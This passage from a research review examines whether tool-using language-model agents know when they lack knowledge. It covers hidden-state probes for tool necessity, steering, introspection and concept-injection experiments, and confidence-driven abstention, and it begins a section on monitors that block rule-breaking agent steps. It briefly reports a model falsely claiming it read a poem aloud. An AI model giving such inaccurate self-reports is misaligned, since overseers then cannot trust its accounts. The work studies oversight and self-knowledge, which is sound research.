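By default, these models call tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools sparingly reduced calls but also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average, with the largest losses on hard tasks. Telling them to reason first about whether they needed a tool was worse for the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because it wrote about calling tools without producing a valid call.

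Sun and colleagues' alternative, Probe&Prefill, lets the probe choose how the reply begins:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the surrounding software copies the hidden state at the last token.
2. The probe computes a probability that the model needs a tool.
3. If the probability is below a threshold, the software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
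4. The model continues from that sentence. It can still do the opposite of what the sentence announces.

The probe adds less than a millisecond per task. At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The results vary a lot between models.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy before → after | Tool calls before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
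| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

The average loss is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, and that gain probably has little to do with the probe's verdicts. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 replaces many "I need to use a tool" openings with "I can solve this directly", yet it reduced this model's calls only from 2,976 to 2,804. Since the content of the opening sentence had little effect on the model's calls, the gain may come from having any opening sentence at all. When the researchers also forced the format of the reply, so that the model had to act in line with the opening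 sentence, the same change in threshold cut its calls from 3,609 to 366 and its accuracy from 79.0 to 33.9 per cent.

The evidence that the probe's signal matters is better for Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues kept the two opening sentences but let other signals choose between them. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 per cent with the probe, 87.1 per cent when they asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools, and 85.6 per cent when they used the probability that the reply would start with a tool call. They also fine-tuned the model in two ways on 6,000 examples of when to call a tool. One raised its calls from 0.94 to 1.00 per task, and the other left them almost unchanged.

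The researchers also tried the method on six public question sets from Search-o1, a framework for agents that search while they reason. Searches fell most on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining two facts. The agent made 56 per cent fewer searches over 250 questions, down from 670 to 297, while accuracy rose from 36.4 to 39.2 per cent, a gain of seven questions. The researchers picked the best threshold for each question set after seeing the results.

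A much simpler change, stating in the prompt that tool use was mandatory, saved almost as many searches. With that prompt, the model made 312 searches and its accuracy was 36.0 per cent. It made about 1.2 searches per question under either method, compared with about 2.7 by default. Most of the saving may therefore come from fewer repeated searches on the same question, rather than from recognising which questions need no search.

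### Invented names and very large numbers

The hard tasks often contain strange names or long numbers, and a probe could do well by detecting those. For example, one task is about the "coolant class" of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", and others contain eleven-digit numbers.

A probe that detected only a task's difficulty level would score lower than the reported probes. Without tools, Qwen3-14B solved about 78 per cent of easy tasks, 58 per cent of medium ones and 15 per cent of hard ones. At these rates, a probe that gave every task at the same level the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with the actual probe's 0.957. The actual probes also worked within each level, though for every model they were weakest on medium tasks, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.91.

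But each level mixes 15 types of task, so a probe can also raise its AUROC by recognising the type. For instance, no model can apply a secret cipher that the researchers made up, while many can count the days between two dates. A stricter test would measure the AUROC within one type of task at one level, such as the medium questions about historical years.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When each probe chose the opening sentence at a threshold of 0.7, accuracy was 84.8 per cent with the original probe and 82.2 per cent with the difficulty probe, with nearly the same number of calls. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore help somewhat. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the original probe is independent of surface cues.

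Results on ordinary questions suggest that such cues matter. The When2Tool probe had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.80 on the Search-o1 question sets, and probes trained on those sets reached 0.64 to 0.84. These questions contain no invented entities, but they also differ from When2Tool's questions in other ways, such as the number of facts they combine.

In a database of companies, a probe that reacts to strange names would usefully flag many obscure firms. But it would miss a famous airline whose founding year the agent never learned. It would also miss a company that went public in 1987, because the agent has a strong but wrong association with that company. Asking the agent about an invented accord cannot test for this kind of error.

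### Ten attempts instead of one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define tool necessity more strictly in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted the model as needing a tool for that question if it failed even once. They used 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, with a search tool.

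The definition suits a requirement that permits few errors, but it is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time will fail at least once in ten attempts about 40 per cent of the time. More attempts give more chances to fail, so going from 5 to 15 raised the average share of questions counted as needing a tool from 26 to 35 per cent on arithmetic and from 22.5 to 31 per cent on TruthfulQA.

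Cheng and colleagues then gave the models the tools and recorded whether they used them. A mismatch occurs when a model calls a tool it doesn't need or fails to call one it does. Mismatches made up 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of cases on arithmetic and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent on TruthfulQA. Their counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic: calls when needed | Arithmetic: calls when not needed | TruthfulQA: calls when needed | TruthfulQA: calls when not needed |
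|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

The search rule applies when the agent needs the tool, and on TruthfulQA the models broke it in 57 to 74 per cent of those cases. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B was slightly less likely to use the calculator when it needed to than when it didn't. No single bias explains the errors, since Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but the search tool too rarely.

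Linear probes could still detect from the hidden states whether a model needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, most of the models had broad regions of layers and tokens where the probe scored above 0.4, but these regions were much smaller on TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe reached 0.4 at 86 per cent of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40 per cent on TruthfulQA.

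Their explanation is that you can tell how hard a sum is by looking at it, while the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a model knows the answer. This is further reason to doubt that When2Tool's high AUROCs would carry over to questions about founding years.

Probes for whether the model was about to call a tool did well on both kinds of question. This fits Kazei's argument that a model has to represent its own decisions but need not represent whether its answers are correct.

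### Need and call point in different directions

Each linear probe has a weight vector, which is the direction in which a hidden state has to move for the probe's score to rise fastest. Cheng and colleagues compared the direction for "the model needs a tool", w_n, with the direction for "the model will call a tool", w_c, using their cosine similarity:

cos(w_n, w_c) = (w_n · w_c) ÷ (‖w_n‖ ‖w_c‖).

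The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each hidden state had two numbers, with the need direction w_n = (1, 0) and the call direction w_c = (0, 1). Moving from (0, 0.2) to (5, 0.2) would raise the need score a lot without changing the call score.

In the two Qwen models, the directions were moderately similar at some earlier positions on arithmetic. In all the models, they were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the late layers, where the model computes its next token. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine similarity at the last token of the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Two random directions in this model's 8,192-dimensional hidden-state space would typically have a cosine similarity of about that magnitude.

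Cheng and colleagues take this to explain why the models don't act on the need signal, but it may be closer to a restatement of that fact. If a model's calls depend little on whether it needs the tool, probes trained on need and on calls will learn different directions. The weight vectors also don't show how the calls would change if the need signal changed.

### Where the errors arise

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues split each case into two steps. The recognition step goes from the actual need to the need probe's prediction at the last token, and the action step goes from that prediction to what the model did. Most mismatches arose in the action step, where the probe's prediction was right but the model did the opposite. They call this a "knowing-doing gap". It also appeared where the probe was very confident, so uncertainty about the need doesn't explain it.

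The evidence shows that the hidden state contains information about need that the model doesn't use. The name also implies that the model recognised its need and then ignored it. That doesn't follow, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples to extract this information, and the model may contain nothing that does the same.

Cheng and colleagues also used the probe to control tool calls, a method called probe-guided decoding. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, the software forced the model to start a tool call. Otherwise, it blocked the token that starts one. The model's action then always matches the probe's prediction, so any remaining mismatch between action and need is the probe's error. The table gives the results on held-out questions. It also gives the mismatch from never calling a tool, which equals the share of all questions in the set for which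 the model needed one.

| Model and questions | The model decides | Never call | The probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | about 14% | 9.42% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | about 26% | 19.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | about 41% | 14.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | about 28% | 15.85% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the probe removed more than three quarters of the mismatches, but taking the calculator away would have removed about two thirds. The probe's advantage over removing the calculator is much larger for Llama. An agent that never called a tool would break the search rule every time it needed one. The mismatch rate does not show this because it gives needless and missing searches equal weight, so a developer should report the two separately.

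On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B was wrong in 41.58 per cent of held-out cases and the probe in 9.42 per cent, so the probe must have been right where the model was wrong in at least 32 per cent of cases, which is most of the model's errors. On TruthfulQA, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only about 11 percentage points, out of an error rate of about 30 per cent. The claim that action is the weak step is therefore much better supported for arithmetic than for facts.

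Asking the model directly did not work as well. When Cheng and colleagues had each model answer "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool, the answers predicted actual need poorly, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Yet on arithmetic the models mostly acted on their answers, and merely being asked changed Qwen3-8B's decision on 49 per cent of the problems. A written answer evidently influences the model's next step much more than a judgement that a probe could read from its hidden state.

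### What sets off a tool call

If need has little influence on whether a model calls a tool, something else must determine the call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one verb in the request can change the decision. In coding tasks with a tool available, Qwen3-8B called the tool when the request said "write" and answered in text when it said "discuss". The researchers collected 500 pairs of prompts where such a change flipped the decision, and averaged the difference between the paired hidden states at layer 24. Adding this average to the hidden state produced a call for every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it stopped the call for every "write"-type prompt.

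The part of the instructions that shows the format of a tool call creates a strong tendency to call, which verbs such as "discuss" suppress. With the full instructions, the probability of a call averaged 0.85 for a neutral request and was 0.004 for a request for analysis. When Gong and colleagues removed the format template, the probability fell to nearly zero for both requests. When they kept only the template, it was above 0.99 for both. They found the same pattern in seven models.

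They selected the prompt pairs because the verb flipped the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often wording matters in ordinary use. The same direction also affected tool calls in long conversations with many tools. Subtracting it stopped 37 per cent of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it produced calls on 70 per cent of the turns that had none. They did not examine whether the model needed the tool, but their results make it plausible that "record the founding year" and "discuss the founding year" would lead the same agent to search at different rates, even though it knows the same things about the company in both cases.

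An agent's own decision and a probe's prediction can also complement each other. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens before each of an agent's steps, split the average into sparse autoencoder latents and trained probes on those. The probes predicted whether the next step called for a tool with 75.3 per cent accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw hidden states did better, but they preferred latents because an auditor can look up what each one responds to. The top latents for GPT-OSS mostly responded to numbers, measurements and formal language, which again suggests that the probe detects the type of request.

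The labels came from the recorded correct next step in a dataset, not from what the model could do alone. The probe therefore measures whether a task normally calls for a tool, not whether this agent lacks the answer. Setting the ten most important latents to zero changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on four of ten steps. This shows which latents the probe depends on, but not that the model uses them to decide whether to call a tool.

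GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these failures, but it also flagged about three quarters of all the steps that required a tool, so its flags seem to have had little connection with whether the model called one.

This near-independence is useful to a developer. Suppose the database agent doesn't know 100 of 2,000 founding years and has the same error rates as GPT-OSS. On its own, it would write about 34 of the unknown years without searching. If the software also forced a search whenever the probe flagged a year, that number would fall to about 8. However, the probe wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the steps that required no tool, so it would also flag roughly 440 years that the agent knows.

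### When the tool makes the answer worse

Those extra searches can make answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a model needs a tool from whether the tool improves its answer. They had models describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, with and without web search. Searching improved 44 per cent of the GPT-OSS-120B descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32 per cent of those that were already good.

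GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the better of the answers with and without search for each entity afterwards would have given 0.94. Part of that gain is luck, because answers vary and picking the better one raises the score by chance, but the gain also suggests that some searches help and others hurt.

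Wu and colleagues found that small classifiers on hidden states were generally better than the models' own reports at predicting whether a tool was needed. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that depends on what the search returns as well as on the model. An agent that knows a company was founded in 1971 could search, find a page about its 1987 stock-exchange listing and write the wrong year. Needless searches are safest when the tool is a reliable registry and the agent has to check that the entry is about the founding.

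### What the rules demand of the signal

A good need probe shows that the agent's hidden state contains information about whether it needs a tool. The agent uses that information only if its tool calls depend on it. When the agent doesn't use it, an outside mechanism such as Probe&Prefill or probe-guided decoding can. These three facts have different consequences for the rules about founding years.

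| What is true | Search rule | Recognition rule |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state carries the information | Not enough, because the agent may write without searching | Not enough, because the agent's own test may not use it |
| The agent acts on the information | Met as often as the signal is right and the agent follows it | Good evidence that the agent has a working test |
| An outside mechanism acts on the information | Met by the combined system, except where the probe misses | Not met by the agent alone |

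Information in the hidden state would satisfy the recognition rule only if knowledge were defined by the ideal operator K. Algorithmic knowledge requires the agent to run the test itself.

The search rule is less demanding because it doesn't matter what triggers the search. A developer who only needs correct entries can therefore let the probe force the search. The requirement then has to apply to the whole system, including the probe and the code that acts on its output, since replacing either could make the system break the rule even if the language model stays the same.

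The way the mechanism intervenes also matters. Forcing a tool call guarantees that the search happens, while a model can ignore an opening sentence, as Llama-3.3-70B largely did. Changing the hidden state directly can turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, let models choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user for clarification and declining. On the small model Phi-3.5, one hidden-state intervention produced 55 more correct decisions overall, but of the 93 already correct decisions it was applied to, 52 became wrong. Such an intervention could push a database agent into a pointless search when the agent would have rightly asked which of two merged companies the user means.

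The recognition rule requires the agent itself to use the signal. To test this, a researcher would have to change the need signal inside the model and see whether the agent's tool calls change. Cheng and colleagues steered their models only along the call direction, which corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions. They argue that steering along the need direction would not be meaningful, because no output faithfully shows what the model recognises. But the output does show whether the model calls the tool, which is enough to tell whether the need signal influences the call.

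*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes a comparable test on a different signal, which marks when one tool call uses the output of an earlier one. Replacing the hidden states in one layer changed what a probe read in a later layer but not which tool the agent chose, so a signal can affect later computation without changing the action.

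If the need signal turned out not to affect the agent's behavior, developers could train the agent to use it, or have software write the probe's result into the agent's context. The agent could then act on that result, though whether an inserted result counts as the agent's own knowledge is a separate question.

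## Whether the model has access to its own uncertainty

If a probe reads from the database agent's hidden state that the agent doesn't know a founding year, the researcher learns this, but the agent may not. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a model might not use information that a probe can decode from it. The recognition rule therefore needs evidence about what the agent itself can access.

### Two conditions for introspection

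Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for saying that a model introspects, in the strong sense of inspecting its own internal states:

- Privileged access: the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
- Second-order computation: the report must come from a state that represents another internal state, for example as a guess.

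Suppose the database agent writes "I don't know when this company started." If it writes this about every company with an odd name, it shows no privileged access, because anyone who reads the name could predict the report. The agent does have privileged access if the report depends on how weakly the network recalls a year. But this may not involve second-order computation, which requires a further state that represents the recall as weak. Weak recall might simply make the words "I don't know" more likely, just as strong recall makes "1987" more likely.

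Singh and colleagues compare a model's access to its own uncertainty to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For example, before copying the variable "year" into a database, a reflective program could check whether a variable of that name exists and what type of value it holds. Every language model uses its hidden states, but it is an open question whether it also represents them in a form that describes them.

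Accurate self-reports can't establish whether a model represents its own uncertainty. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state's length exceeds a threshold might detect tampering reliably without representing tampering. A model can also have privileged access to facts about itself without representing its own internal states. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but a model could do this by working out its answer internally and basing the prediction on that answer.

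Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Privileged access is easier to test, and the results of several well-known experiments can be explained without it.

### Predicting labels made from activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models, using sentences that describe moral and immoral acts:

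1. The researchers chose a direction in the model's hidden states at one layer.
2. They ran each sentence through the model, measured how far its average hidden state lay along that direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1.
3. They showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one.

The labels describe the model's own hidden states, so a correct answer looks like a report about them. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and fairly well on principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. It was less accurate on the components that explained less of the variation. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activity.

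In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might read a text that says it is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer dominated inside the model, sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The database agent faces the same kind of conflict when a registry contradicts the year the agent recalls.

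Singh and colleagues tested whether these tasks required the model to access its hidden states. They trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. On the principal-component labels, these classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions.

For the moral direction, the researchers randomly shuffled the moral labels and fitted a new direction to them. The new direction was still a real property of the hidden states, so a model with full access to those states could have reported it, but it no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always giving the more common label.

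On the conflicting beliefs, the classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing about the conflict. They were right 48 to 57 per cent of the time and at least matched the model in every comparison. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are, a shortcut that correctness probes can also take.

The re-tests show that a model could have succeeded in the original experiments without privileged access, but models may still have it. A model might be unable to report an arbitrary direction but still have access to the few internal signals that it regularly uses. Its own uncertainty is plausibly one of these signals, and shuffled moral labels can't test whether the model has access to it.

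Dillon Plunkett and colleagues obtained a positive result with better controls. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between items such as condos using randomly drawn weights for each item's features, which the training examples never stated. When asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Models without this training gave answers that had almost no correlation with those weights.

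Even so, the models might have learned a fact about their preferences during training instead of observing a decision as they made it. An agent could similarly have learned that it is bad at recalling when small family firms were founded. That would make it more cautious about all such firms but wouldn't tell it which firms' founding years it doesn't know.

### Noticing an injected concept

A researcher can change a model's hidden state directly and ask whether it notices, which rules out the possibility that the model is relying on clues in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for dust, and did the same for other concepts. He then told the model that researchers could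 inject thoughts into it, added a vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

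In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The vector had influenced the model's words without leading it to report an injection. Uncertainty might likewise influence the year a database agent writes without the agent recognising that it is guessing.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the model's internal processing rather than its earlier output, and the report must derive from an internal representation of the state. This last requirement is close to second-order computation, and Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet it.

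Singh and colleagues point out that something unusual had happened in every trial with an injection. To separate the two, they added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and favored "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

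This is good evidence that Llama and Qwen detect irregularity in general. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could name an injected concept and still copy out an unrelated sentence in their input, so they can sometimes distinguish injected concepts from text. Singh and colleagues also note that a model could represent its own state correctly without distinguishing whether a prompt or an injection caused it.

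A detector of irregularities would be a poor test of what an agent doesn't know, because it might respond to an odd company name whether or not the agent knows when the company was founded.

### Changing activations on request

Li and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. After seeing labelled examples, a model could produce a sentence whose hidden state matched a requested label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can do this without access to its activations, because if the examples with that label are kind, it can write an obviously kind sentence.

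They therefore told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, but the model saw only a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions the score rewarded one label, in others the opposite label, and in others it was random. If a model can control the activation, the probe's output should end up higher when the score rewards high values than when it rewards low ones.

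Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests across four models, three datasets and five layers, measuring both the probe's output and the model's own verdict on the sentence. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 tests, but every effect was small, and most of the significant results came from the sentiment data. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) followed up with ten models in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They found no control over activations in seven models and small but consistent control in the other three.

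Success on this task would show that a model can use privileged access to control its activations, but failure wouldn't show that it lacks access. The recognition rule also requires the database agent to detect and act on the uncertainty it already has, not to raise or lower it on request.

### Does low confidence cause abstention?

An agent that declines to answer because its confidence is low is using its own uncertainty, whether or not it can describe it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests for this by steering the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. The model answered multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. From the questions it answered correctly, the researchers took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average hidden state of the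 weak group from that of the strong group to get a "high confidence" direction.

They then steered the model on 500 other questions. It abstained on 28.2 per cent without steering, 7.0 per cent when steered strongly towards high confidence, and 66.5 per cent when steered strongly towards low confidence. Using a statistical breakdown, they attributed 67 per cent of the effect to confidence shifting between abstaining and answering, and 26 per cent to a change in how confidence led to abstention.

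These results show less than they seem to. The direction came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may only represent an inclination to abstain. The breakdown is also close to circular. The model abstains when that option is more probable than each of the four answers, and the measure of confidence was the change in the difference between these probabilities. The measure was therefore likely to explain most of the effect.

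Measuring confidence before the model can abstain avoids this circularity. In GPT-4o, confidence measured this way predicted later abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, although it was a poorer guide to correctness than answer probabilities were. These results are correlations, so they don't show whether confidence causes abstention.

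Kumaran steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction derived from its stated confidence rather than its choice to abstain, after removing the part shared with confidence based on token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. This is better causal evidence, but it is also ambiguous, because Kumaran's behavioural results suggest that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, and changing that readiness would change how often the model abstains.

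The model also does not seem to have hidden access to whether its answer is right. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. With both kinds of confidence accounted for, the rest of that signal predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). If the database agent is confident that a company was founded in 1987, but the company actually went public that year, a mechanism like this gives the agent no reason to abstain.

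To state its confidence, the model had to judge an answer it had already given. The researchers consider this consistent with second-order processing, but not proof of it. A model that reads "1987" in a prompt can judge the year's plausibility in the same way whether the model or someone else proposed it.

Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would make second-order representation more likely. For the database agent, they would look like this:

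- The state generalises. It responds when the agent lacks a birth date or a capital city as well as when it lacks a founding year.
- Other processes use it as information. It makes the agent search, hedge or lower its stated confidence.
- It is separable from its usual cues. It responds to a famous airline with a missing year, but not to an obscure firm whose year the agent knows.

The steering experiments mainly bear on the use of the state, and only for the decision to abstain.

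### Accounts of self-knowledge that demand less

A developer can reply that a safety requirement doesn't need introspection in this strong sense. The rules for the database agent exist to keep guesses out of the database. They serve that purpose if information about the agent's ignorance is available to the agent and controls what it does.

Some definitions of introspection are close to the idea of a model having access to its own uncertainty. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The paper also discusses Kammerer and Frankish's proposal that introspection requires a system to represent its current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour.

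Even Comșa and Shanahan's definition excludes some reports. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it can't do. But they accept a case where Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature, the setting for how random its output is, was low, on the grounds that its recent replies had been consistent and focused.

A model that relies on its own visible text in this way is easy to mislead. Aoki and colleagues describe a later experiment in which models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

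Philosophers have also proposed accounts of human self-knowledge that need no inner monitor. On the inferential account, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of reasoning they use to understand others. The database agent could draft ten answers, see that they include 1985, 1987 and 1991, and infer that it is guessing. Anyone who saw the drafts could infer the same, but the agent would still have a good reason to search. Like semantic entropy, this method misses wrong answers that the agent repeats in every draft.

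On the "transparent" account, a person answers the question "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. The database agent would ask itself when the company started. If it could recall no year, it would conclude that it doesn't know. If it confidently recalled 1987, it would conclude that the company started then, and probably also that it knows this. In Stalnaker's logic, believing something likewise implies believing that one knows it. The transparent method therefore works for gaps in the agent's memory but fails for confident errors.

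Algorithmic knowledge is one of these less demanding accounts. It requires the agent's own test to return "Yes" for "I do not know the year", but the test need not represent the agent's ignorance. Even a threshold on the length of a hidden state could qualify if the agent itself ran it.

Singh and colleagues would object that this sets too low a standard for self-knowledge. An agent that looks up every company with an odd name also uses available information to control its behavior, yet it need not represent anything about its own memory. If such an agent rarely writes a wrong year, a developer who cares only about the entries has no reason to mind that it lacks such a representation.

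The difference matters when the list of companies changes. A rule based on odd names stops working on a list of famous ones, so it is useful to check whether a signal responds to ignorance or only to its usual cue. A mechanism that only triggers searches also can't help when the search tool is down and the agent should tell the user that it is unsure. A state that many processes can use as information about the agent's ignorance might handle both cases. The rule therefore doesn't require second-order representation, but evidence of it would be a reason to expect the agent to follow the rule in untested situations.

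### A probe's verdict in the context

Suppose the software around the agent runs a probe before each entry and adds the line "You do not know this founding year" to the context. If the line is true and the agent acts on it, does the agent now know that it doesn't know the year?

The argument that an agent can have access to its own uncertainty depends on what counts as the agent. van Duijn and colleagues define it as a language model together with a harness, the code that builds its prompts and runs its tools. They argue that the whole system may have a capacity that the model alone lacks. They cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook someone reliably consults can play the same role as memory and should count as part of that person's cognitive system. Similarly, a person with diabetes who reads a low value on a glucose monitor knows that their blood sugar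 is low, even if they feel nothing.

Algorithmic knowledge supports the same answer. If the agent includes the probe, the probe's result is part of the agent's local state. One could even say that the language model by itself knows of its ignorance, in the way it knows anything else it reads. The recognition rule doesn't specify how the agent must learn of its ignorance, and people often learn about their own ignorance from others.

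The verdict can also alert an agent to ignorance it was unaware of, which is then no longer an unknown unknown.

One objection is that the verdict may be wrong. With the 85/15 probe and a 5 per cent base rate of ignorance, only about 23 per cent of flags are correct, so when the agent reads that it doesn't know a year, it usually does know it. The software could instead write that there is a 23 per cent chance that the agent doesn't know, which may be accurate but is much weaker than recognised ignorance.

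The agent may also disregard the verdict, as Llama-3.3-70B largely did with the opening sentences that Sun and colleagues' probe chose. One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that the way the verdict enters the context matters. He placed an out-of-place word, "bread", in an earlier reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. A model might similarly disown a verdict that the software writes as the model's own words. Presenting the verdict as a measurement from a tool would avoid this.

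Connecting the probe to the model creates other difficulties. The probe's verdict stays in the context after a search has found the year, so the software has to run the probe again and mark the old result as out of date. But the hidden state it then reads depends on all the earlier text, including the first verdict, so a probe trained on prompts without verdicts may partly respond to its own previous output. If a developer moves the same model to a product without the probe, the model also loses the recognition of uncertainty that the probe provided.

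These are mostly reasons to demand a reliable probe and a stable connection, and Clark and Chalmers's notebook has to meet similar conditions. They don't show that knowledge must be inside the language model. It is reasonable to say that the combined agent knows it doesn't know the year if the verdict is true, comes from a sufficiently reliable probe and controls the next action. But this gives no reason to say that the model had access to its own uncertainty before the software added the verdict.

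If the software forces a search without telling the model why, there is a weaker case that the model recognizes its own uncertainty, because it can't use the probe's result to explain the search to a user or to decide what to do if the search fails.

A developer can find out how much the model contributes by replacing some of the probe's verdicts with random ones. If the agent follows the random verdicts as readily as the real ones, its decisions to search depend on the probe alone. If it more often disregards the false ones, for example by writing a year it knows even when told that it doesn't, the model must be using some information of its own.

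## Writing and monitoring the requirement for a tool-using agent

For software to enforce a probe's verdicts, a developer has to specify what the agent may do after each one. The developer can write this requirement as a formula and check it with a monitor, a program that follows the agent's steps as they happen and reports or blocks any step that breaks the formula.

### The rules in temporal logic

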